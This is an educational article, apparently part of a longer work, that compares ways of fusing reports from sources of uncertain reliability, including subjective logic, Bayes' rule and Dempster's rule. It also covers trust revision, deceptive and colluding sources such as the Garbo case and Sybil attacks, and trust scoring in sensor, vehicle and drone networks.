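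For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the analyst can correct this by using 2p − 1 as the trust value. The patrol then gets 0.50, the drone 0.80 and each account 0.40, and any single report gives the same probability as Bayes' rule. The fused result becomes 37 per cent if the accounts count separately and 17.5 per cent if they count as one group. With separate accounts, the result is still far from the one Bayes' rule gives, and with one group it is still about twice as high.

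The rest of the gap arises because Bayes' rule multiplies odds, while cumulative fusion adds observations. Suppose that of nineteen independent sources, each as reliable as one of the accounts, ten report "passable" and nine report "not passable". Under Bayes' rule, nine reports on each side cancel out and the remaining one makes "passable" 70 per cent probable. Cumulative fusion after discounting by projected trust gives 53 per cent, because slightly more than half of the evidence supports "passable".

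A share of the evidence is a sensible answer to a question about how often something happens. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch (2013), in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion*, give the example of a mobile network that records where a subscriber goes. Cumulative fusion shows the subscriber's usual locations with increasing certainty, but it may not be suitable for finding the subscriber at a particular moment. The bridge question is also about one moment, so Bayes' rule, which gives 8 per cent, is the better choice if the error rates are sound and the sources are independent once the accounts have been grouped.

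Jøsang nevertheless recommends cumulative fusion for some questions about single facts, such as whether a fingerprint, voice and face all belong to a particular person. For these he suggests a final step, *uncertainty maximisation*, which converts as much belief and disbelief as possible into uncertainty without changing the projected probability. With the accounts grouped, the opinion on the bridge would become (0, 0.63, 0.37). That removes the impression that the bridge is partly passable, but the probability remains 18 per cent, which still disagrees with Bayes' rule.

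The two methods also give different weight to prior knowledge. Suppose the bridge is normally passable on nine days out of ten. With the accounts grouped, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 8 to 44 per cent, because prior odds of 9 to 1 make the final odds nine times higher. In subjective logic, changing the base rate from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the probability only from 18 to 21 per cent, because the base rate has the weight of two observations and the reports have the weight of almost 29. An analyst who has good statistics on how often the bridge closes would therefore lose most of the benefit of those statistics by using cumulative fusion.

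Bayes' rule can also use a different error rate for each answer. If the drone recognises 95 per cent of impassable bridges but wrongly reports 20 per cent of passable ones as impassable, its factor is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 instead of 9. With even prior odds and the accounts grouped, the probability that the bridge is passable rises to 14 per cent. Discounting uses a single trust value per source, so it cannot make this distinction unless the analyst keeps a separate trust value for each answer.

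Subjective logic has the advantage of including a measure of uncertainty in its result, although this measure can be misleading. The drone's projected trust would be 0.90 and the fused uncertainty would be the same whether its record contained 18 reports or 1,800. Discounting by belief alone preserves some of the difference between the two records.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's doctors

Subjective logic grew out of *Dempster–Shafer theory*, an older way to represent ignorance that has no base rates. A source divides one unit of belief among sets of possible answers. Belief assigned to the set "meningitis or concussion" supports the pair without favouring either, and belief assigned to the set of all possible answers represents complete ignorance.

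Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every share of belief from one by every share from the other. If the two shares are compatible, their product goes to whatever answers they have in common. If they are incompatible, the rule discards the product. It then scales up what is left so that the total is 1 again:

combined belief in x = (sum of products whose common part is x) / (1 − K)

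where K is the total of the discarded products, or the *conflict*.

In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which this gives a strange result. Two doctors examine the same patient:

| Diagnosis | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The only compatible pair is tumour with tumour, whose product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales this 0.0001 up to 1, so a tumour becomes certain in the combined result even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

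Jøsang replies that Zadeh applied Dempster's rule to the wrong kind of problem. He uses the same numbers for two friends choosing a film. Alice strongly prefers *Black Dust*, Bob strongly prefers *White Powder*, and each gives 0.01 to *Grey Matter*. Neither will watch the other's favourite, so *Grey Matter* is the only film they can see together, and the rule correctly chooses it. On this view, the rule is for combining constraints that nobody may violate. Doctors can be wrong, so Jøsang would combine their diagnoses by weighted fusion, which gives 0.495 to meningitis, 0.495 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour.

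Each doctor in the example rules out a different diagnosis by giving it a probability of zero. If both are right to do so, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Multiplying their probabilities by Bayes' rule, with the three diagnoses equally likely at first, gives the same result. The example is therefore as much a warning about absolute statements from fallible sources as an objection to Dempster's rule.

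The result changes if Alice and Bob leave a little room for error. In another version of the film example, each reduces their main preference by 0.01, to 0.98, and leaves 0.01 uncertain. Dempster's rule then gives 0.49 to each favourite and lowers *Grey Matter* from 1 to 0.015. Discounting each doctor slightly would have the same effect on the diagnosis. Anyone using the rule on conflicting reports should therefore check how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the inputs.

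Some critics consider the problem more fundamental. In *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Dezert, Wang and Tchamova use another example to argue that the rule does not pool evidence the way people expect. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch acknowledge that the rule can give clearly wrong results when people use it to combine independent beliefs about the facts, whether the sources agree or conflict.

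On the bridge example, with the same discounted opinions as before, Dempster's rule gives a 76 per cent chance that the bridge is passable if the accounts count separately and 7 per cent if they count as one. With separate accounts, it discards 97 per cent of the products as conflict and bases its answer on the other 3 per cent. It therefore suffers most from double counting:

| Method | Passable, four separate accounts | Passable, one group |
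|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 52% | 8% |
| Discounting and cumulative fusion | 44% | 18% |
| Discounting and Dempster's rule | 76% | 7% |

Dempster's rule works well when reports rule out possibilities. If two neighbouring base stations detect a phone, it must be where their areas overlap. If two distant stations detect it at the same moment, K is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Jøsang and his co-authors interpret this as a possible system error that needs investigating.

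### Problems with three or more sources

In 2017 Jøsang and two co-authors published formulas for cumulative and averaging fusion with any number of sources. In 2018 van der Heijden and colleagues reported that these formulas were inconsistent. The formulas divided by zero when at least two opinions had no uncertainty and at least one other had some.

The error comes from a step that multiplies each source's belief by the uncertainties of all the other sources. If two sources have zero uncertainty, every product includes a zero, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero and the result is undefined. This would happen if two officials said with complete certainty that a bridge was open and a resident was fairly sure that it was.

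The correction is to use the ordinary formula only when every opinion has some uncertainty. Otherwise the program drops the uncertain opinions and averages the rest. The paper's description of the correction requires all uncertainties to be "zero" in the ordinary case, which appears to be a slip for "non-zero". Jøsang's 2018 paper states the condition correctly, and he and his co-authors also put a corrected version of the 2017 paper online.

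The corrected formula is consistent, but it treats an opinion without uncertainty as unlimited evidence, so one source that claims to be certain can override any number of careful ones. A program should therefore discount reports before fusing them and never give a source a trust value of exactly 1.

Another problem with averaging is that the result depends on the order when a program fuses more than two opinions in pairs. Suppose one person has seen the ferry sail 12 times and two others have seen nothing. Averaging all three at once gives four observations. Averaging the two people without evidence first, and then adding the observer, gives six. Starting with the observer and one of the others gives three. Weighted fusion also depends on the order, so van der Heijden and colleagues provide a formula that fuses all the opinions in one step. Cumulative fusion gives the same result in any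 order because it only adds up the observations.

### An objection to subjective logic itself

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* that they cannot recommend subjective logic for fusion. One of their main objections is that when two sources both believe a statement, the product of their beliefs does not appear in the numerator of the formula for cumulative fusion, which they call the consensus rule. They consider this illogical because that product represents direct agreement.

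If two sources each report a belief of 0.60, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.40, Dempster's rule counts the product 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 as support and gives a combined belief of 0.84. Cumulative fusion leaves out the 0.36 and gives 0.75. Agreement raises the belief under both rules, but by less under cumulative fusion.

Jøsang's derivation explains why the product is missing. Each opinion represents three observations in favour, so together they represent six, and 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The formula expresses this addition in terms of belief and uncertainty. Adding observations is a coherent way to fuse opinions, so the objection is not decisive. It would be if fusion had to find what two statements have in common, as Dempster's rule does. A more serious limitation is that adding observations estimates a frequency, which causes much of the disagreement with Bayes' rule about the bridge.

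Dezert and colleagues also found that Jøsang's publications had converted opinions into evidence in different ways. The opinion (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) represents three observations for and one against under the 1997 version, but six for and two against under the version from 2003 and 2004. A draft book from 2013 handled prior knowledge differently again. The criticism was fair because two programs that followed different versions would calculate different amounts of evidence from the same opinion.

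Van der Heijden and colleagues reply that Jøsang's 2016 book on subjective logic gives one clear conversion, which resolves what they regard as the main issue. Jøsang's 2018 paper uses the same approach, with a prior weight of 2 divided according to the base rate. Dezert and colleagues had also objected that nobody could recover an opinion's base rate from a beta curve alone. The newer papers avoid this problem by storing the base rate separately from the evidence.

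The reply contains little about the consensus rule. Van der Heijden and colleagues urge readers to take the criticisms seriously but consider them sufficiently resolved, and they cite continued publication on subjective logic as evidence. Continued publication shows that researchers find the method useful, but it doesn't show that the method gives correct answers. The critics also have an interest in the outcome, since Dezert helped develop a competing approach, Dezert–Smarandache theory. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory for the Combination* presents the theory as a way to handle uncertain and paradoxical sources and introduces two new combination rules.

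### Choosing a method

Jøsang's 2018 paper provides a series of questions for choosing a fusion operator. If completely contradictory opinions should produce no result, the analyst uses Dempster's rule, which Jøsang extends with base rates and calls *belief constraint fusion*. Otherwise, the analyst asks whether two identical opinions should make the conclusion more certain. If so, cumulative fusion is suitable. If not, the analyst chooses between averaging and weighted fusion, depending on whether a source with no evidence should affect the result.

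Another option, *consensus and compromise fusion*, keeps the belief that sources share and turns the conflict between them into less specific belief. If one witness is certain that Oswald killed Kennedy and another is certain that he did not, the result is complete uncertainty. If two doctors favour different diagnoses, the result is support for "one or the other".

Jøsang's questions do not include Bayes' rule, which is often the best choice for a single fact when the error rates are known. An analyst also cannot choose a method just because it gives a sensible answer once. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch describe someone who finds the total number of apples in two baskets by multiplying the numbers in each, which gives the right answer when each basket holds two apples but usually fails for other numbers.

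| Method | Conditions that call for it |
|---|---|
| Discounting by projected trust | The relying party has good grounds for its base rate for unknown sources |
| Discounting by belief alone | Sources without a record should have no influence |
| Weighting the evidence | Sources report numbers of observations and do not exaggerate them |
| Bayes' rule | The question is about one fact, the error rates and prior odds are known, and the sources are independent or their dependence is part of the model |
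| Cumulative fusion | Sources have separate observations of how often something happens |
| Averaging fusion | Sources judge the same evidence, and those without a view should lower confidence |
| Weighted fusion | Sources judge the same evidence, and those without a view should have no effect |
| Consensus and compromise fusion | Shared belief should remain, and conflict should make the answer less specific |
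| Dempster's rule | Each source reliably rules out some answers, and complete contradiction should stop the process |

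## Dealing with conflict and deception

The drone reports that the bridge is impassable, but the four social-media accounts report that it is passable. If the reports describe the same moment, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone does not show which. Some contradictions involve no error. Jøsang and colleagues note that two sources may see different results in short samples of a random process, and that conditions may change between observations. A river that blocks a bridge in the morning may fall by the afternoon. Jøsang and colleagues would consider revising trust when sources disagree about the same situation at the same time, or when the relying party learns that a report was far from the truth.

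### Revising trust after a conflict

*Trust revision* means changing the trust placed in sources because their reports conflict. In the method that Jøsang and colleagues propose, the relying party discounts two reports as usual and then, for a yes-or-no question, follows these steps:

1. Find the difference between the projected probabilities of the two discounted reports.
2. Multiply the certainty of one report (1 − u) by the certainty of the other.
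3. Multiply the results of steps 1 and 2 to get the *degree of conflict*.
4. Give each source a share of the revision, equal to its report's uncertainty divided by the sum of both uncertainties.
5. In the trust opinion about each source, multiply belief and uncertainty by 1 − (share × degree of conflict), and add what they lose to disbelief.
6. Discount the original reports again with the revised trust, and fuse them.

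Step 2 keeps the revision small when either report is very uncertain, because such a report has little influence. Step 4 reduces trust more in the less certain source.

If the accounts are counted as one source, the discounted opinions on "the bridge is passable" are (0, 0.90, 0.10) for the drone and (0.70, 0, 0.30) for the accounts. Their projected probabilities are 0.05 and 0.85, a difference of 0.80. Their joint certainty is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. The degree of conflict is the product of the difference and the joint certainty, or 0.50. A quarter of the revision applies to the drone and three-quarters to the accounts, so trust in the drone falls from 0.90 to 0.79 and trust in the accounts from 0.70 to 0.44.

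Both before and after the revision, cumulative fusion of the two reports gives a 23 per cent chance that the bridge is passable. The uncertainty rises from 0.08 to 0.18, which is reasonable given how seriously the reports disagree.

If neither source has a track record, the method gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Suppose the tourist with the restaurant tip has no evidence about the local or the traveller who contradicts him, but starts with a base rate of 0.9 for both. If each speaks with complete certainty, her trust in each falls to 0.57.

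Jøsang and colleagues tested the method on simulated pairs of advisers, each with a fixed probability of giving a true recommendation. They measured the correlation between the error in an adviser's opinion and how much the method revised that opinion. For random pairs the correlation was 0.33. When an adviser who was right 10 per cent of the time was paired with one who was right 90 per cent of the time, it was 0.77 for the worse adviser and −0.05 for the better one, whose opinion was revised almost regardless of its error. The method therefore works best when the other source is good, which the relying party may not know.

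### Taking the length of a record into account

Sensoy, de Mel and colleagues (2013), in *TRIBE*, also treat conflict as a reason to reduce trust, but they revise trust in the individual reports and leave the source's general record unchanged. Arunkumar, Sensoy and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning with Streamed Uncertain Information from Unreliable Sources*, explain the approach and apply it to incoming military reports.

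Two discounted opinions conflict, on this definition, if the belief in one and the disbelief in the other add up to more than 1. No single opinion could then contain both. The drone's 0.90 against "passable" and the accounts' 0.70 for it add up to 1.60, so the program must reduce trust in one or both reports until the total is 1. It could do this in many ways. TRIBE chooses the one that requires the fewest imaginary errors, which its designers call *speculative evidence*. For a source with r right and s wrong reports,

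imaginary errors = (r + s + 2)² / (s + 1) × (1 − x) / x

where x is the fraction of the original trust that remains. Halving the trust in the drone's report would take 200 imaginary errors, and halving the trust in the accounts' report would take 33. A long record with few mistakes is therefore expensive to overrule.

| Trust in the report | Drone | Accounts as one source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conflict | 0.90 | 0.70 |
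| Jøsang and colleagues' method | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| TRIBE | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Bayes' rule, even prior odds | 0.79 | 0.21 |

If the error rates are sound, Bayes' rule resolves the conflict without a separate revision step. When two sources contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and here the odds are 9 to 2.33 that it is the drone. A revision step is more useful when the error rates are in doubt, for instance because a source may have started to lie.

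*Reasoning about Uncertain Information and Conflict Resolution through Trust Revision*, by Şensoy, Fokoue and colleagues, gives an example in which an aid organisation wants to move injured people along the only road out of a village. Local civilians, who have been right four times out of four, report that an armed group has bombed the road. The police, who have been right ten times out of 13, report that it is safe. The paper puts trust at 0.83 for the civilians and 0.79 for the police, so a rule that kept only the more trusted report would discard the police report. Taking the length of each record into account instead cuts trust in the civilians' report to 0.49, but in the police report only to 0.76. The figures contain two slips. The usual formula gives the police a trust of 0.73, not 0.79, and the reduced values fit a simpler version of the paper's formula for revising trust, which uses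 only the length of each record.

The formula above can also give too much protection to a source with a long record of accuracy. In *Reasoning with Uncertain Information and Trust*, Sensoy, de Mel and colleagues describe an informant who reports vehicles on a mountain road while acoustic sensors detect nothing. The informant has been right 10 times and wrong 12 times, and the sensors have been right 1,000 times without an error. The formula leaves trust in the sensors unchanged but lowers trust in the informant's report from 0.46 to 0.22. In the scenario, however, a trusted coalition partner has also seen activity on the road in aerial images, and the sensors' past accuracy is little evidence of whether they are working properly today.

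The researchers compared four ways of resolving conflicts in simulations with ten sources. One deleted every conflicting report, one deleted the report from the less trusted source, one discounted both reports according to trust, and one used the evidence-based method. After each of ten rounds, the relying party learned the truth and updated its records.

When honest sources never made mistakes and liars always lied, all four methods did equally well, because the liars soon lost their influence. When honest sources gave false information 10 per cent of the time, deletion did worse than discounting, and discounting by trust did slightly better than the evidence-based method. *Strategic liars* behaved honestly until they had gained trust, gave false information and then returned under a new identity. Against them, discounting by trust did clearly worse than the evidence-based method after a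 few rounds.

Arunkumar and colleagues report a similar result for liars who waited until their trust exceeded 0.7 before lying. The two discounting methods performed alike when there were few liars, but the evidence-based method was much better when there were many, probably because liars who exploit their trust quickly have short records. The same method would benefit a deceiver who spent years building a record.

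### Inferring how a source behaves

A low trust value does not show whether a source guesses or deliberately reports the opposite of what it knows. *FUSE-BEE* (Şensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2015) separates these cases by distinguishing three types of source. An honest source passes on its opinion, a random source gives one unrelated to the truth, and a flipping source swaps belief and disbelief before reporting.

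In FUSE-BEE, the relying party first compares its own opinions with each source's past reports on the same questions to estimate how often the source is honest, random or flipping. Kaplan, Şensoy and de Mel (2014), in *Trust estimation and fusion of uncertain information by exploiting consistency*, had already used such comparisons to estimate trust. In simulations, FUSE-BEE's average error in these estimates was about 0.225 with five shared questions and below 0.1 with ten or more, on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

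When a new question arrives, the program estimates how each source is behaving. Testing every combination would be impractical, since 20 sources with three possible behaviours give about 3.5 billion combinations. The program therefore groups similar opinions and assumes that all sources in a group behave alike. The simulations produced about eight groups on average, which reduces the number of combinations to 6,561. The program chooses the most probable combination. It then keeps the honest opinions, replaces the random ones with vacuous opinions, swaps the flipped ones back and adds up the evidence.

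Şensoy and colleagues tested the fusion step on sources of which 20 per cent were mainly honest, 30 per cent mainly flipping (knowing the truth but reporting its opposite) and 50 per cent mainly random. Each source followed its main behaviour 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two 15 per cent. Flipped reports therefore outnumbered honest ones, averaging 31.5 per cent of the total against 26 per cent.

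FUSE-BEE's error was about 0.23 with five sources, 0.1 with ten and 0.01 with more than 80. The errors of the two methods compared with it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 with ten or more sources. One discounted each report by the source's probability of honesty, and the other also added flipped reports, discounted by the probability of flipping. Both used each source's average behaviour and could not distinguish its honest reports from its flipped ones. When sources almost never changed their behaviour, all three methods had low errors.

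The program in the fusion test used the true behaviour probabilities, so the results do not reflect errors in estimating them. The simulated sources also chose their behaviour independently and at random, whereas real deceivers may coordinate and may change their behaviour when they discover how the program works.

### Ignoring or inverting a liar

Suppose the four accounts act as one source and are right only 20 per cent of the time. The patrol and the drone make the odds 27 to 1 that the bridge is impassable, so if the analyst ignores the accounts, the chance that it is passable is 3.6 per cent. Bayes' rule automatically treats the accounts' report of "passable" as evidence that the bridge is impassable, because a report from a source that is right 20 per cent of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The chance that the bridge is passable then falls to 0.9 per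 cent.

Ordinary discounting moves the result the wrong way. With a trust of 0.20, the accounts' report still counts as weak support for "passable", so cumulative fusion gives 5.7 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent without the report.

Inversion is less useful when a question has many possible answers. If an informant who always lies names one of five roads as the enemy's route, the analyst can rule out that road but does not learn which of the other four the enemy will take. If all five were equally likely beforehand, the probability of each remaining road rises only from 20 to 25 per cent.

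Inversion also works only while the source keeps lying. Once the account holders realise that the analyst reverses their reports, they can mislead the analyst by telling the truth. Suppose they now report correctly 80 per cent of the time and again say "passable". The right estimate would be 13 per cent, but an analyst who still inverts the report would stay at 0.9 per cent. If the analyst starts believing them, they can go back to lying. If they mix true and false reports equally, their reports contain no information.

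*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) assumes that an attacker knows the rules of the system, a principle borrowed from cryptography. On that assumption, an analyst should ignore a deliberate liar unless there is good reason to think the liar cannot adapt. A sensor with crossed wires cannot adapt, so inverting its readings is safe while the fault remains. Ignoring the accounts gives up the difference between 3.6 and 0.9 per cent, but it prevents them from influencing the analyst.

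### Betraying a good reputation

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, German intelligence highly valued an agent in Britain, the Spaniard Juan Pujol García, who was really working for MI5, the British security service, under the code name Garbo. He and his case officer invented 27 sub-agents and built the network's reputation with reports that mixed false and accurate information. Some of the accurate reports were worthless by the time they arrived. In 1942 he sent a letter about the Allied landings in North Africa that had a postmark from before the landings, but the British delayed it until afterwards. The Germans could see that he had been right, and they blamed the post for the delay.

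Garbo also sent a warning about Normandy in the early hours of D-Day, too late to help the defenders. Three days later he used the trust he had earned to report that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Dummy equipment and false radio traffic supported this story, so his message seemed independently corroborated. German commanders kept strong forces around Calais for weeks. The Germans awarded him the Iron Cross that summer.

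A program that only counted his correct and incorrect reports would have made the same mistake. After 40 correct reports and no errors, it would put his reliability at 0.98 and let his next report multiply the odds by 41. A forgetting factor would not help, because his record contained no errors before the one that mattered.

One defence is to cap the trust placed in any source. A cap of 0.90 would limit any single report to odds of 9 to 1, however good the source's record. But it would also reduce the influence of an honest informant who had earned more trust than that, which could be harmful if nobody else had access to the facts.

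Another defence is to credit a source only for correct reports that arrived in time to be useful and that an enemy would have wanted to hide. Garbo's late letter would not have counted in his favour. Under this rule, a deceiver has to give away real secrets to build a false reputation. But the rule also leaves many honest sources with short records, because most of them rarely learn anything that valuable.

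### Fake identities

Garbo's 27 sub-agents are an early example of what computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*, in which one party controls many identities. All 27 reported through him, so anyone who traced their reports to that common channel would have counted them as one source. Online accounts controlled by one party may share no visible channel, and creating another may cost almost nothing.

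*Anduin* (2026), a paper on reputation in markets where AI agents trade, shows how cheaply an attacker can defeat three plausible ways of ranking sellers. Let ε be the cost of a very small payment:

| How the system ranks a seller | The attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By the number of different buyers who have paid it | Pay oneself from n fake buyers | nε |
| By the number of its buyers who share a seller with the person asking | Make each of n fake buyers also pay a seller that this person uses | 2nε |
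| By how much those similar buyers have spent | Make one small payment to a seller this person uses and one large payment to oneself | 2ε |

If ε is one cent and the attacker needs 1,000 fake buyers, these attacks cost $10, $20 and two cents. The large payment costs the attacker almost nothing because it returns to them, even though weighting by money looks like a stronger test than counting buyers.

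*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* recommends making new identities hard to obtain or linking each one to a unique real-world identifier. Either measure hinders *whitewashing*, in which someone with a bad reputation starts again under a new identity. But linking reduces privacy, and an informant in a dangerous place may refuse to report under a real name.

Registration does not guarantee that each identity belongs to a separate party. *ReputationChain* (2026) notes that even in supply chains open only to approved companies, one participant may control several valid identities through subsidiaries. A blockchain, which the data-sharing survey presents as an effective defence, can make it hard to alter an old rating, but it cannot show that the rating was honest when someone entered it.

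A system that cannot verify identities can distrust newcomers until they prove trustworthy. The paper on scientific publishing calls this distrust an inherent social cost.

### Slander and collusion

An attacker can also reduce the influence of good sources. In *bad-mouthing*, participants give competitors unfairly poor ratings. Weighting each rating by the rater's own record, as TRAVOS does, limits the damage, but a genuine warning from someone without a record then has little effect. If a first-time witness truthfully reports that a trusted informant is a fabricator, the program cannot distinguish that report from slander.

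Trust revision also lets attackers reduce trust in a source by contradicting it. Suppose five new accounts, each with a trust of 0.50, say one after another that the bridge is passable. If a program applied Jøsang and colleagues' method after each report and kept the revised value, trust in the drone would fall from 0.90 to 0.63 without anyone checking the bridge. TRIBE limits this damage because it does not change the source's record, but a source that has become unreliable therefore keeps its good record until somebody learns the truth.

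Sources *collude* when they support the same false report or give one another good ratings. *RDPP-TD* (2025) considers workers who are paid to collect data with their phones. Some of them may submit similar false data to mislead the truth discovery program and claim the reward. The system also aims to keep workers' names, locations and reputations private, but those details may be the ones that would reveal that several workers are the same person or know one another.

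*Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network in which AI models rank one another's answers. The program measures how often two participants support each other and reduces their weight when this exceeds a threshold:

new weight = old weight × e^(−λ × (mutual support − threshold))

The threshold is typically 1.2 times the expected level, and λ is between 10 and 20. Suppose the expected level is 0.50, which makes the threshold 0.60, and λ is 10. A pair with mutual support of 0.80 keeps 14 per cent of its weight. Two good participants who often prefer each other's answers because those answers are right might reach 0.65 and would lose 39 per cent of their weight. Colluders who know the rule can stay just below the threshold.

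The diversity model also offers some protection against collusion, unless the colluders can disguise themselves as several groups.

### Lying only on the question that matters

A source may report honestly on every routine question and lie only once. Keeping a separate record of the source's accuracy on each subject does not help if it lies about a subject on which it has always been accurate.

In a doctoral thesis on checking information from unreliable sources, Staab proposes *spot checks*, in which the person or system questioning a source mixes in questions whose answers it already knows. If one question in ten is a check and the source cannot tell which, a source that lies once has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, rising to 88 per cent if it lies 20 times. A source that can recognise the important question can lie on that one and still pass every check.

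Spot checks therefore find habitual liars well but do little to prevent a single betrayal. They also take time and money, because the relying party pays for answers it does not need. Fortytwo uses known answers more sparingly. A participant whose reputation falls below a threshold loses all its remaining reputation and must pass a full test to return. Participants that have behaved well so far do not have to take that test.

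When the stakes are very high, the analyst can require an observation that the source could not have influenced, such as an engineer's inspection of the bridge. This may put the engineer in danger or delay the convoy, and an enemy who wanted only to cause delay would then have succeeded.

### When most of the sources lie

Suppose seven sources answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the analyst has no track record for any of them and no other way to check the answers. Three give one set of answers and four give the opposite set. The four may have agreed on a lie while the three are honest, or the reverse, and the analyst would receive the same reports either way.

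Nothing in the reports distinguishes the two cases, so any fixed method gives the same result in both and is wrong in one. A method that chooses at random, taking the answers of the four with probability q, is right with probability q in one case and 1 − q in the other, so no weighting scheme can raise both probabilities above one-half. Asking more questions would not help as long as the liars kept their stories consistent.

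Many methods for handling conflict between sources assume that the majority is honest. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) suggests rating each source by how little it conflicts with the others if there is no record of its reliability. *Conflict Handling in Time-Dependent Subjective Networks* extends trust revision from two sources to many by considering which way the majority leans. Like truth discovery, both methods reduce trust in honest sources when most sources share a lie.

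Recent research has not removed the limit. According to the data-sharing survey published in 2025, many trust systems still lack full resilience to sophisticated attacks. The defences in the 2025 and 2026 work mostly either make a dishonest majority harder to create, by making identities costly or penalising sources that support each other, or bring in known answers from outside.

The analyst needs a *trusted anchor*, meaning information that the liars do not control, such as a checked answer or a direct observation. FUSE-BEE could cope when flipped reports outnumbered honest ones because its behaviour estimates are meant to come from the relying party's own observations.

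In the example with seven sources, checking one answer would show which group was wrong on that question. It would settle the other nine questions only if the same group had lied on all of them. If the groups might have lied on different questions, the analyst would have to check each answer that mattered. An enemy who learns which sensor the analyst relies on for these checks also has a strong reason to forge its readings.

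## Sensor networks and connected vehicles

Machines that monitor the same place can check one another's reports constantly, whereas an intelligence analyst may wait months for a chance to check an informant against a direct observation. If two cameras cover a junction and only one shows a lorry, a program can detect the discrepancy within a tenth of a second. It can also check reports against physical limits, such as the fact that a car cannot be in two places at once.

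A car that reports ten times a second can repeat the same error 600 times a minute, for example when mud covers part of its camera lens. A machine's reliability can also change too quickly for its past record to be much use. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2023), in *To Fuse or Not to Fuse*, studied drones that fly close to structures, where many sensors work badly. Their software fused data only from sensors that were consistent with one another at that moment. This gave more robust and accurate results than fusing data from all the sensors all the time. The consistency measures were also informative in real flights, including a bridge inspection.

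### How MATE scores vehicles and objects

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a trust system for vehicles and fixed sensors that share what they detect. MATE stands for "multi-agent trust estimator", and an *agent* is any vehicle or sensor in the network. The system is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over a legitimate agent and can therefore pass every cryptographic check.

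Each agent turns its detections into *tracks*, each a running estimate of one object's position and movement. MATE keeps one trust score for each agent and another for each track, because an uncompromised car may report a reflection as a pedestrian, and a hijacked car may report nine real objects along with one false one. The program can therefore reject one track without discarding everything else from the same car.

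To update the scores, the program predicts what each agent should be able to see from its position and field of view. If an agent's tracks include an object that others report, this supports trust in both the agent and the object. If the object is within the agent's view but missing from its tracks, this is evidence that either the object is false or the agent is wrong. An agent that cannot see the object's reported location provides no evidence.

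The program expresses each comparison as a value v between 0 (distrust) and 1 (trust), with a confidence c. It then applies the Beta update, with α and β as the running totals for and against:

new α = old α + sum of (c × v)
new β = old β + sum of (c × (1 − v))
trust = α / (α + β)

The designers can multiply the amount added to β whenever v falls below a threshold, so that agents lose trust faster than they gain it.

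Trust then affects the estimate of each object's position. MATE uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The *gain* sets the size of the correction, and MATE weights the gain by trust. Suppose the filter predicts that a cyclist is 20 metres away, an agent reports 26 metres, and the gain is 0.5. The estimate would normally move to 23 metres. If a trust of 0.2 simply multiplied the gain, the estimate would move only to 20.6 metres.

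### Tests on cars and drones

When Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE under attack, it significantly reduced the error in the fused estimates and accurately identified compromised agents.

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) adapted the approach to drones in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*. They simulated up to 50 drones with downward-facing cameras over a city. Each drone shared positions and tracks instead of video, which takes about 35 kilobits a second for one tracked object, compared with almost 500 megabits a second for uncompressed high-definition images.

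The drone version uses trust as a weight when it averages tracks. If two drones with a trust of 0.9 place a car at 10 metres and a third with a trust of 0.2 places it at 16, the weighted average is 10.6 metres instead of the unweighted 12, assuming all three have the same margin of error. The method deliberately keeps the fused margin of error as wide as a single drone's, however many drones agree, to guard against circular reporting.

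The average depends only on the ratios between the weights, so three drones with a trust of 0.1 each would produce the same average as three with 0.9 each. The program therefore also flags any track whose own trust score is too low.

In one test with 25 drones, attackers began to insert false objects after 1.5 seconds. The share of reported objects that were real fell at first, with or without trust scores. When trust scores were used, it returned almost to its earlier level within the few seconds the test lasted. In other tests, Hallyburton and Pajic varied the share of compromised drones from 10 to 80 per cent. Performance fell as more drones were compromised, but it remained better with trust-based fusion than without it.

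The scores became more accurate as the number of drones increased from 10 to 50, because more of their views overlapped. In one layout with ten drones, one drone's view did not overlap with any other, so the rest could not assess it. If a drone reports a false tank in a field that only it can see, these comparisons cannot expose the false report. Wrong starting assumptions about which drones are trustworthy also do the most damage when drones are sparse.

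The simulation left out delayed and lost messages, on the grounds that the network software can store data until it arrives. Storage prevents loss but not delay. A car at 50 km/h moves about four metres in 0.3 seconds, so an honest report that arrives late could look false.

The doctoral dissertation *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (Hallyburton, 2025) adds a check on whether the objects in a scene make sense together. The check might help where no second observer has a view, but the evidence so far comes from feasibility studies.

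Recent work on drones has also returned to military coalitions. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes Lassfolk and Kari's proposal to admit different partners' drones to a shared swarm using certificates. It also describes SHIELD, a system tested in simulation that tracks trust between drones and calls in a human when certain events occur.

### Misbehaviour among road vehicles

Connected cars broadcast their position, speed and direction, and some also share what their sensors detect. Digital certificates show that a message came from a registered sender and that nobody altered it on the way, but its contents may still be wrong. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, defines *misbehaviour* as incorrect motion data, whether intentional or not, so a broken sensor and a hacker can trigger the same alarm.

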